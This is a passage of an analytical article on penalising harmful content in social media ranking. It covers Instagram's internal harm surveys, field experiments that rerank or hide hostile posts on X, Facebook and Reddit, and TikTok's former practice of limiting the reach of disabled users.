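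The two estimates fit the deck's separate results for boys and girls. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said they had been bullied, while 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves. In his testimony two years later, Bejar gave the corrected figure for sexual advances but repeated the original figures for the other two problems. The corrected numbers are still alarming, since about one in eight of these children received an unwanted sexual advance in a single week. However, the numbers depend on who finished the survey, because age was the last question and only 67.5% of respondents reached it.

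A penalty in the feed could prevent only some of these experiences. According to Instagram, 68.6% of people who reported unwanted advances had received them in direct messages, which the feed algorithm doesn't rank, and 93.8% didn't know the sender. Limits on who may message a child would help more with these advances. A ranking penalty is better suited to posts that make people feel worse and to self-harm content. Of the people who saw self-harm content, 31.9% had come across it in the feed or in Stories.

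Instagram also asked many of the questions of a holdout group that had not received the well-being teams' changes from the first half of 2021. It chose a sample size large enough to detect differences of one percentage point. The deck names only two improvements: fewer people had seen violent images that bothered them, and fewer had trouble posting. Worries about data privacy had grown. Half a year of work on users' well-being had thus changed the answers little, and the effect of a new ranking penalty might also be hard to detect.

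### The gap between users' reports and broken rules

Bejar sent this email on the day Frances Haugen testified before Congress, Fortune (2023) reported. In it, he wrote that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience every week. Only 1% of them reported it, and Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases. Out of a million users, that would be 510,000 with a bad experience, 5,100 who reported it and about 100 who got the content taken down.

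Meta's public reports make harm look much rarer because they use prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. In a complaint, the State of Tennessee quotes an estimate of 0.05% to 0.06% and calls such figures misleading. A complaint by 33 states, covered by Social Media Today, includes both measures for roughly the same problem. Meta said that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech, whereas 19.3% of Instagram users reported in TRIPS that they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

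Much of this gap arises because one measure counts views and the other counts people. If 10.5 of every 10,000 views contain hate speech, and they are spread evenly, a person who sees 200 posts a week has a 19% chance of seeing at least one that does. At 2,000 posts a week the chance is 88%, which could make the survey result look low. Hate speech probably reaches some people repeatedly and others hardly ever, and many people scroll past it without noticing. Both of Meta's numbers could therefore be accurate, but a parent who reads "0.1% of views" will not guess that a fifth of users encounter the problem.

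The two measures also cover different posts. Bejar testified that by 2015 Facebook knew that well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no rule. Half of the experiences that teenagers called most intense involved content that looked harmless to outsiders. When his daughter posted about cars, somebody commented "Get back to the kitchen", which upset her deeply but was nowhere near a violation. Bejar's documents include a 2013 presentation by Facebook and Yale researchers, in which a 16-year-old boy had flagged a post as bullying because somebody announced in it that they had got contact lenses and no longer needed glasses. The post may have mocked him, or he may have pressed the wrong button. Even a model trained on survey answers would need some information about the two people.

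Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the survey covered Instagram users worldwide and did not define unwanted advances precisely. Both points are correct. The 13% isn't a figure for American children, and people in different countries may understand the question differently. But the recipient decides whether an advance was unwanted, and a strict definition would have had the same problem as prevalence, which includes only what the company has defined. Meta's TRIPS team made a similar argument internally, writing that the company sometimes defines problems differently from its users and that it needed their answers to check whether people notice product changes meant to reduce harm.

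Bejar wanted Instagram to set targets for reducing the harms people reported. He told Tansa that when staff put such targets into their monthly or quarterly goals, the targets disappeared after senior executives reviewed the goals. This is only his account, but it would explain how the company could measure reported harm for years without using it in ranking.

### The Neely index

Outsiders can ask the public about their experiences in general, though they can't ask Instagram's users about particular posts. The *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, follows a nationally representative panel of 1,965 people. Panelists report whether they have personally experienced something on a platform that affected them negatively, seen content they thought was bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt meaningfully connected to others. The negative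 experiences include things they only witnessed, according to *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*.

The survey's first round ran from March to May 2023 and asked about the previous 28 days, according to USC Marshall's *Neely Unveils Purpose-Driven XR Library*, so its percentages aren't comparable with Instagram's weekly ones. Motyl (2025) reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* that by January 2025, people were using social media less and having more positive experiences on some platforms, while bad experiences had mostly held steady.

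Unlike company surveys, the index uses the same questions for every platform, and no company can change the wording or withhold the results. But its panel is too small to measure the effect of a single ranking change. If a quarter of the panel uses a platform and 15% of those users report a bad experience, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the index might not detect a one-tenth reduction, from 15% to 13.5%. The index also can't supply training data, because the answers don't refer to individual posts.

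### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

The Twitter audit mentioned earlier, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did ask about individual posts. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and her colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated these roughly 20 tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

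The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings vary in the chronological feed. Tweets picked by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The ranked tweets also made users feel worse about their political opponents (0.17). Overall, users wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but among political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less (−0.18).

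The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent. The feed showed the ten tweets with the most points. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and tweets from the other side became rarer. Readers apparently wanted fewer insults aimed at their own side but didn't mind those aimed at their opponents. A harm penalty that relies on the viewer's own answers would probably have the same bias, because hostile posts often hurt someone other than the viewer, as in the example of the ridiculed pupil.

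Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they favoured tweets without hostility instead, hostile content fell sharply and people didn't see more of their own side. This tie-break works like a very small harm penalty that decides only between posts a person wants equally. It suggests that a platform can combine what viewers want with a separate judgement about harm to others, and that viewers would lose little.

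In the audit, the researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, whereas a platform has thousands. Polite posts from the other side might have done well if there had been more of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also can't show what people would post if this kind of ranking lasted for months.

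### The case for asking users

*Better Feeds*, the 2025 report by Moehring and colleagues, comes from a working group of 16 specialists convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. They don't accept that platforms must choose between today's feeds and purely chronological ones, which they say reward spam-like posting. They want platforms to optimise for users' long-term value, and they consider answers to in-feed surveys a clearer sign of what a person wants than clicks or likes. They also want continuous holdout experiments of at least 12 months, with published results and outside audits. These could reveal delayed effects like those Facebook's two-year test found. They consider more regulation possible outside the United States, and say platforms there should measure and disclose the harm that recommendations do to at-risk groups.

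In their 2024 review, Cunningham and colleagues say the two most promising steps platforms could take soon are using surveys about individual posts more widely and measuring quality better. They cite a 15-day test in 2020 in which Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with users staying longer, but the review found no clear public evidence of this.

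The review also supports asking narrow questions, because ranking changes often affect how many people report a particular kind of bad experience but rarely have a measurable effect on general well-being. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly improve how people felt about their lives. In a separate 2020 experiment, Instagram's changes made the bullying that users reported less severe but not less frequent. Asking only whether bullying had occurred would have missed the improvement.

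These works are not fully independent of each other. Four of the review's ten authors also belonged to the *Better Feeds* group, and Milli co-wrote the review. The works' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments they cite.

### When most warnings are false

As with YouTube's borderline videos, when harm is rare, many of the flagged views are false alarms. Suppose 2% of views cause harm, and a model flags 80% of these along with 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 views, it flags 160 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only about one in four flagged views is harmful.

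A platform that hid every flagged post would thus remove three harmless views for each harmful one. Still, a flagged view has a 25% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.4% for an unflagged one (40 out of 9,350). The penalty formula can use this difference as long as H(u, p) is well calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the views with an estimate of 25% are harmful. The system would then subtract a quarter of v from a flagged post's score. Subtracting all of v would penalise flagged posts four times as heavily as the evidence justifies.

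The example is probably too optimistic. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of around 0.2 with people's survey answers, where 1 would be perfect. The model in the example has a correlation of about 0.43. At the same false-alarm rate, a model with a correlation of 0.2 would catch only about 38% of harmful views, and about one in seven or eight flagged views would be harmful. The comparison is rough, because the platform's figure wasn't specifically about harm and some questions are easier to predict than others.

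Accuracy also depends on the user. If a user has an eating disorder and 20% of the diet videos in their feed harm them, four out of five of the videos flagged by the model from the example would be harmful. For a user harmed by one in 500, only one in 32 of the flagged videos would be. A single cut-off for everybody would therefore work badly, and an average over all users would hide the effect on the people with the most to gain. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. They cite research on a version of YouTube's recommender that reduced "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

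A model that adapts to such differences has to learn which users are vulnerable. To protect a girl with an eating disorder, the platform must in effect infer that she has one, and it could misuse or leak that sensitive information. The platform could instead let users say what they want to avoid, but few change their settings.

### Mood and worthwhile distress

Someone who has had a bad day may give every post a worse rating, but this alone has little effect on the order of their feed, because the feed only compares posts for the same viewer. If a bad mood raises the estimated probability of harm by three percentage points for every post, the system subtracts the same extra amount from each score and the order stays the same. Mood does distort the ranking when it coincides with a type of content. If people read the news late at night, when they are tired and irritable, the model may attribute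 their worse ratings to the news.

A more serious objection is that people sometimes value what upsets them. A survivor's account of abuse or a video about an illness in one's own family can be painful but worth watching. If the survey asked only whether a post was distressing, the penalty would push such posts down along with insults. The platform could also ask whether the person would rather not have seen the post, and penalise only posts that were both distressing and unwanted. That would make the survey longer and leave even fewer answers that report harm.

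The wording of a survey question has a large effect on the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes the respondent angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most answers were a 4 or a 5. A company could choose a mild question that draws few negative answers and then report that its feed does almost no harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which a platform tries wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a demotion it already wanted. The choice of question therefore determines what counts as harm as much as the choice of weight does, and outsiders would need to see both.

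### How close platforms have come

No platform appears to have said publicly that it subtracts a prediction of user-reported harm from its ranking score. Predictions of other survey answers are common. Five of the seven platforms at the 2023 workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' review already used models that predict survey answers, but the surveys in the public examples mostly ask whether a post was enjoyable, informative or worth the viewer's time. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute says its authors know of no platform that asks users about every item it shows.

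Facebook's "bad for the world" demotion used the closest method, although its survey asked users about harm to the world instead of to themselves. Facebook also tested a model that predicted dislike, trained on users' clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post. Users in the test called posts worth their time 3.3% more often than a control group did, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Because the model was trained on clicks, Facebook could use survey answers to check the result without collecting hundreds of thousands of them for training.

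Instagram could apparently already estimate which posts tend to make people feel worse about themselves. Its researchers planned to combine the 2021 survey answers with data that included how many posts high in "negative experience content" each person had viewed that week, taken from a table on social comparison. It's unclear from the slide deck whether the feed used these estimates. Instagram staff had also proposed limiting how much beauty and fashion content from influencers a user sees, which requires no predictions about individuals but also restricts people who enjoy such posts.

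In 2023 Bejar was still asking lawmakers to require a similar system, in which teenagers could mark a recommended post with a reason such as "it makes me feel bad about myself" and platforms would use these answers in their recommendations. He said Facebook and Instagram already offered this kind of feedback for advertisements.

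## Field experiments that rerank or hide hostile posts

Outside researchers can test a harm penalty without a platform's help. Since 2022, several groups have asked volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before the reader sees it. The extension demotes or hides hostile posts for some volunteers and leaves the feed unchanged for others. Because the researchers assign the feeds at random, they can attribute later differences between the groups to the penalty.

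### How the extension changes a feed

The extension intercepts posts before they appear on the screen and sends their text to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post. The extension then displays the posts in a new order. This takes time, and people may use a slow feed less. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the largest of these experiments, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore made the server wait exactly half a second before returning any feed, including the control group's unchanged feeds.

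The extension reranks posts after the platform has chosen a few dozen using its engagement predictions and any penalties it applies. The researchers can reorder or hide these posts, or add others they have collected themselves, but they can't search all of the platform's posts for better ones.

### A score for anti-democratic attitudes

To demote hostile posts, researchers first need a definition of hostility that a model can apply. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from a political science measure of attitudes. Social scientists' questionnaires and rating guides have to be precise so that different people can apply them in the same way. Jia and colleagues turned the measure into instructions for human raters and then into prompts for GPT-4. They call the result a societal objective function,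 a goal for the ranking algorithm that represents a social value instead of engagement.

The measure covers eight attitudes: animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of other people, a wish to keep one's distance from the other side, and biased judgement of politically disputed facts. The model rates how strongly a post promotes each one and adds up the ratings.

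Jia and colleagues tested the idea on a feed of political posts they had assembled. Human raters scored the posts for the first study, which had 1,380 Democratic and Republican participants. Those whose feed demoted high-scoring posts showed 0.25 standard deviations less animosity towards the other party than those who saw an engagement-based feed. Removing and replacing the posts reduced animosity by 0.20. Neither change made people engage less or rate the feed worse. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones, and a feed that used them to demote posts again reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, this time among 558 people.

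These effects are probably larger than a platform could expect, because the test feed was entirely political and most people's feeds are mainly about other things.

### Ten days on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, including Jia, looked for the same eight attitudes in real feeds. *Science* published the experiment in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model identified the political posts in each volunteer's "For You" feed on X and counted how many of the eight attitudes each post expressed. A post with at least four counted as hostile, so a post that expressed only contempt for the other party would have stayed where it was, as would a call for violence that expressed at most two of the other attitudes.

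The researchers recruited Americans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 of them completed the ten-day study. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. After that, in one experiment with 727 people, the researchers pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of half the participants. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, they added hostile posts from the participant's own political side, collected from other volunteers' feeds. Before the change, hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. Demotion cut the number they saw by 91%, while the added posts raised it by 23%.

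Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The margins of error are wide (the true warming could be anywhere between 0.15 and 4.06 points), so it is hard to say why a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size.

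The researchers also put short questions into the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and seeing more hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. These differences had disappeared in the survey after the experiment. The penalty seems to have made people feel better while they were using X without changing how they remembered their week there.

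Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small. But participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. In the experiment that added hostile posts, both rates were higher than in the control group. Chance could explain these differences in a sample of this size, but the experiment can't rule out a loss of a sixth of likes, which would matter to a company.

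### What people do when toxic posts disappear

Hiding hostile posts altogether did reduce engagement in one experiment. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2022). Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or hostile, whatever the subject. The experiment had 742 participants, according to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers. In a 2023 draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported that 6.6% of the content displayed in participants' feeds was toxic.

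People whose extension hid this material spent less time on the three platforms, looked at less content and saw fewer advertisements. They spent more time on other social media, which the extension didn't cover. This is bad for a company because the advertising income goes to a competitor, and the reader may meet the same hostility there. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious. Someone may open a vicious comment thread out of curiosity without wanting to see more like it, and a recommender that counts clicks can't separate the two motives.

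The participants' own posts and comments were also less toxic, so a platform that demotes hostile posts might also reduce the number that people write. In the experiment, the people around each participant still had ordinary feeds. If everyone saw less hostility, everyone might write less of it, and the effect could grow over time.

Engagement may have fallen simply because hiding posts made the page slower or less smooth. The researchers planned a further trial, *Perception of browser extension*, in which the extension hides random Facebook posts with different delays. They expected delay to make no difference, but said they would adjust their earlier estimates if it did.

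### When hiding toxicity made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression. The experiment followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers, some of them during the 2024 election campaign and the rest outside it. After six weeks, participants whose browser extension hid toxic posts scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on these symptoms than the control participants, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher.

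Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people who no longer saw toxic posts. Some control participants had an extension that hid an equal share of posts at random, and their mental health didn't change, so gaps in the feed don't explain the effect. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from people like themselves rather than from big accounts, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where users follow topics more than friends. The researchers conclude that people often learn from hostile posts what their friends and political allies are arguing about, so they may feel left out when those posts are hidden.

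The cut-off is another possible explanation. The extension used Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that predicts what share of human raters would call a text toxic, and hid everything above 0.33. It could therefore hide a post that two out of three people would not call toxic, which might include much of the banter between friends. A higher cut-off that caught only clear abuse could affect readers quite differently.

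The result also needs replication. If symptom scores follow a bell curve and everyone's rises by 0.15 standard deviations, at most about 6% of people cross any one threshold. A rise of 12 percentage points is still possible, because the researchers counted anyone who crossed the threshold on either of two questionnaires and the effect may have been strongest near the cut-offs. Chance may also have added to the rise. Stray and colleagues, with a much larger sample and a different questionnaire, found no effect on well-being. But they mostly reordered, replaced or added posts, so their experiment doesn't directly contradict this one.

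Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still see reason for platforms to act on toxic posts, because hate speech can lead to violence against people who never see it. They suggest covering such posts with a label that readers can click through, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions. The second idea would work badly against bullying, where the hostile posts often come from people the victim knows.

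### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, with $60,000 in prizes and a field test for the winners. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge newsletter, 21 teams entered and eight reached the final. The organisers tested three entries and added two simpler rankers built on new Perspective classifiers. Jigsaw partly funded these two. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people.

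| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict clichés about Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
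| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of differing politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines ratings of both parties with answers about how comfortable people would be having friends from each. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Part of this came from people rating their own party lower, so their ratings of the other party rose by less than 1.5 points. Piccardi's figure of 2.11 covers feelings about the other party alone, so the two results differ more than 1.5 and 2.11 suggest.

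The second ranker in the table is the only one with a harm penalty in the sense used so far. It scored each item as

bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where each term combines several classifier scores. Suppose a moving personal story scores 0.6 for bridging but also contains a furious attack, with a toxicity of 0.7, while a calmer post scores 0.5 and 0.1. If neither has a persuasion score, the story gets 0.25 and the calmer post 0.45. Without the penalty the story would rank first. The formula doesn't include predicted engagement, so a popular post couldn't outbid its penalty as it can on X or Facebook.

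Comparing this ranker with the first one in the table should show what the penalty adds. Only the version with the penalty reduced polarisation significantly, but the difference between the two was not significant, so Stray and colleagues are right to say only that demoting hostile content "may be" important. Add News reduced polarisation as much without demoting anything, although its participants learned no more about current events.

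The team had to discard several classifiers. The nuance classifier responded mostly to a comment's length, which Facebook had used in 2018 to decide whether a comment was significant. The profanity and flirtation classifiers flagged too many constructive posts. In a 2026 lecture announced in SICSS's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Ceren Budak, one of the researchers, listed the reliance on toxicity scores among the project's difficulties.

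Participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Only Diverse Approval reduced time on X. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform can sometimes improve its feed for society without losing business. This may have been easier on X because the weights it published in 2023 heavily favoured predicted replies over likes. If the feed still worked that way in 2024, a ranking that didn't prioritise replies might have had the side effect of keeping people on X longer.

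Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on questions taken from the Neely index. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, accounted for most of this decline. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, and news can be depressing. The ranker with the harm penalty showed no significant decline. The index combines good and bad experiences, so a lower score could mean fewer meaningful conversations rather than more unpleasant encounters.

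### How much the effects amount to

In standard deviations, demotion had about six times as large an effect in Jia and colleagues' prepared feed as in the six-month field test. The effect in the ten-day experiment on X was somewhere in between. The 2.11-point change there is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, if ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 points. One would expect the effect to shrink as hostile posts become a smaller part of what people see in a day, but the studies also used different rankers and questions.

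The researchers often convert their results into years. Americans' feelings towards the two parties have drifted apart by about 0.6 points a year, so Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-point effect with two and a half years of change. The conversion is correct but makes a small effect sound large, because the yearly drift is slow. Someone who rated the other party at 20 before Piccardi's experiment would on average have rated it at 22 afterwards. According to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, other attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly single sessions, have an average effect of 5.4 points. Those gains may not last, according to the same review, whereas a platform could leave a ranking change switched on.

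Earlier experiments run with Meta gave participants a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation. One plausible reason is that they didn't target hostility directly, since a chronological feed can be as hostile as a ranked one. But the newer results are close to the limit of what the experiments could detect, so it is too early to consider the matter settled. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that results from one platform or one year may not hold for another.

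Effects on engagement varied across the experiments. Hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent, demoting partisan hostility had no clear effect, and the five rankers had effects in both directions. This may be partly because readers who scroll far enough can still find a demoted post but not a hidden one. None of the tests lasted long enough to reveal a late reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year test.

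### What a browser extension can't change

The volunteers differ from other users. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to find their 9,386 participants, and nearly half of those who installed the extension didn't keep it for a week. Only 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout rates were similar in all groups, so the comparison remains fair, but the result may not apply to people who would never install such an extension. Piccardi and colleagues also turned away everyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened.

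The extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants could still see the ordinary feed on their phones, which dilutes the effect. The same change in the phone app might have a larger effect.

The largest gap is that extension experiments can't show how people who write posts would respond to a platform-wide change. An author whose post disappears from a few hundred volunteers' feeds won't notice and has no reason to write differently. If a platform demoted hostility for everybody, politicians and publishers would find out which posts still reached an audience. Stray and colleagues expect them to become more constructive, which would add to the benefit. Facebook's history suggests they might also learn to get around the classifier, for instance by putting an attack inside a touching personal story.

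For the same reason, these experiments provide little evidence about bullying. An extension in a ridiculed pupil's browser could hide the post from that pupil, but the rest of the class would still see it. The main purpose of demoting such a post is to shrink its audience, which benefits the ridiculed pupil, who may not be looking at the feed at all. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to change the feeds of an entire school and then ask its pupils how they had been treated.

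### Who decides which attitudes count as harmful

A penalty on political attitudes is harder to justify than one on insults, because people disagree about which attitudes are harmful. Jia and colleagues answer that feeds already promote values implicitly, and that it is better to state those values openly. The study of users' values on X described earlier supports their first claim, since X's ranking favoured posts about tradition and held back posts about caring for others. But the existing bias doesn't give anyone in particular the right to decide which values an algorithm should promote instead.

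Some of the eight attitudes are less clearly harmful than others. Few people would defend partisan violence, but opposing a compromise between the parties is ordinary politics, and the compromise may be a bad one. Distrust can also be justified. The model in Challenging Stereotypes was prompted to mark a post as conspiratorial if it "promotes/reflects a lack of social trust", and the ranker excluded posts that scored high on this or on pessimism. An accurate report about a government cover-up could score high on both. Requiring four of the eight attitudes, as Piccardi and colleagues did, protects many such posts, but they could have chosen a different threshold.

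It is also uncertain how much harm the penalty would prevent. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that dislike of the other party leads people to support political violence or undemocratic conduct. In their own experiment, polarisation fell slightly, but support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side didn't measurably change, so the doubt remains. If the dislike does little damage by itself, a platform would be restricting political speech just to improve a survey score. However, trust in other people also rose slightly in the experiment, which is some evidence of a wider benefit.

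The researchers tried to make their methods acceptable to both parties. Jia explains in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that her team reordered posts and removed none because of possible concerns about censorship. In her earlier study, participants didn't feel that demotion or removal threatened free speech. But they were judging as readers, and nobody asked the people whose posts were demoted. Most of Piccardi's participants didn't notice that the extension had affected their feed, even though in practice it hid nine in ten hostile posts from some of them. If a platform did the same for everyone, people who write hostile posts would lose most of the audience for those posts, and it would matter little to them that the posts were still online.

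The finding that Democrats and Republicans responded alike also applies only to readers. A classifier could make both groups of readers friendlier while demoting posts by one party's supporters twice as often as posts by the other's. Such an imbalance wouldn't prove that the classifier was unfair, because one party's supporters might write more posts that call for violence. To test for unfairness, auditors would have to check the classifier's labels against the judgement of raters from both parties, then compare its error rates on each side's posts.

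The decision can be shared in several ways. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, academic judges chose the winning entries, and some of them also co-wrote the paper reporting the results. Diverse Approval in principle leaves the choice to both parties, since a post has to appeal to Republicans and Democrats alike. In the experiment, however, the team used GPT-4o-mini to predict what an average member of each party would think, and didn't systematically check the predictions against real people's answers. Jia and colleagues would like the public to help choose the values. Readers could also set the penalty themselves, but, as with Facebook's settings, that wouldn't protect the person a hostile post is about.

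## TikTok's anti-bullying limits and other penalties that hit the wrong people

Harm penalties usually reduce the reach of posts that might hurt someone. In 2019, TikTok also had rules that limited the audience of videos by people who might be bullied, to protect them. Köver and Reuter describe these rules in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, drawing on internal documents and conversations with a source at the company.

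### "Risk 4" and "Auto R"

The rules covered people whom TikTok considered likely to be bullied because of their "physical or mental condition". TikTok's examples were facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome. Moderators marked videos of disabled people as "Risk 4", which meant the videos could be seen only in the country where they were uploaded. A video from Germany could reach at most 5.5 million users instead of about a billion.

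TikTok gave a stricter mark, "Auto R", to videos by people it thought particularly vulnerable. A video received the mark automatically when it came up for moderation, after 6,000 to 10,000 views. Once a marked video passed a certain number of views, TikTok stopped recommending it in the "For You" feed, where most of a video's audience comes from. Köver and Reuter don't give that number, which may differ from the 6,000 to 10,000 views that led to moderation.

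Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether someone had one of these conditions, sometimes from a video only 15 seconds long. They also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos got the "Auto R" mark whatever they showed. Some of these users used the hashtag #disability or called themselves autistic in their profiles. Others were fat and self-confident, and a striking number displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

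According to the source, staff repeatedly objected to the rules, but decision-makers in China dismissed their comments. A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had chosen the rules early on to counter bullying and never meant them to last. The documents show that the rules still applied in September 2019. In a statement reported in Law Street Media's *TikTok Accused of Discrimination Against Persons With Disabilities*, the company conceded that "the approach was wrong" and said it had moved to more nuanced anti-bullying policies and in-app protections and improved its technology for detecting bullying. It would not tell Köver and Reuter how long the old rules had applied or whether it had consulted disability organisations about the new ones.

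TikTok may not have hidden such videos only to protect their creators. The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* describes other internal documents, in which TikTok instructed moderators to suppress posts by users deemed too ugly, poor or disabled, in order to attract new users. These instructions were separate, so they don't prove that the anti-bullying rules were a pretext. But if TikTok wanted to keep certain people out of sight, it had little reason to look for a better way to protect them.

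### How hiding victims lowers recorded bullying

No figures on bullying under these rules have come out, but a hypothetical example shows why the rules could have looked successful. Suppose a disabled woman's video would normally get 200,000 views, with one viewer in 2,000 leaving a cruel comment and one in 200 leaving a friendly one. TikTok could cap the video at 10,000 views, or leave it uncapped and use a filter that removes 60% of the cruel comments.

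| | No measure | Cap on the video | Filter on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 200,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Cruel comments | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Friendly comments | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cruel comments per 10,000 views | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A team with a target for the number of cruel comments would choose the cap, even though viewers would be as cruel as before and the woman would lose 95% of her audience. Measuring cruel comments per view across the platform wouldn't correct this. The 190,000 views she loses go to other people's videos, and if those attract a tenth as many cruel comments, the platform's rate falls too. Even a survey of users would show an improvement, because the woman would truthfully report less bullying.

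The difference shows up only in the last row of the table, and only if the platform calculates that row separately for people at risk of being bullied. The platform could also treat these people's reach as a guardrail metric and launch no anti-bullying measure that reduces it.

TikTok's rule was explicit, so it was easy to recognise once it leaked. A machine-learning model could produce the same outcome without a written rule. If engineers train a model to predict which videos will attract bullying and subtract its estimate from the ranking score, the model will learn that videos by disabled people often attract it. Constantin Grosch of the German disability organisation AbilityWatch told Köver and Reuter that measures should restrict the acts and not the victims. In a ranking formula, this means penalising the hostile comment, or the account that wrote it, instead of the video.

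One woman on the list, Annika, posts dance videos. When two of them went viral, her followers rose from 800 to 10,000, and she received hateful comments for two or three months, some telling her to kill herself. She now has more than 22,000 followers and says that the people who see her as a role model have made her stronger. A cap would have prevented the hateful comments, but it would also have kept her from gaining these followers. Somebody else might have preferred the smaller audience, which is a good reason to offer the cap as a setting.

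### What classifiers learned from their labels

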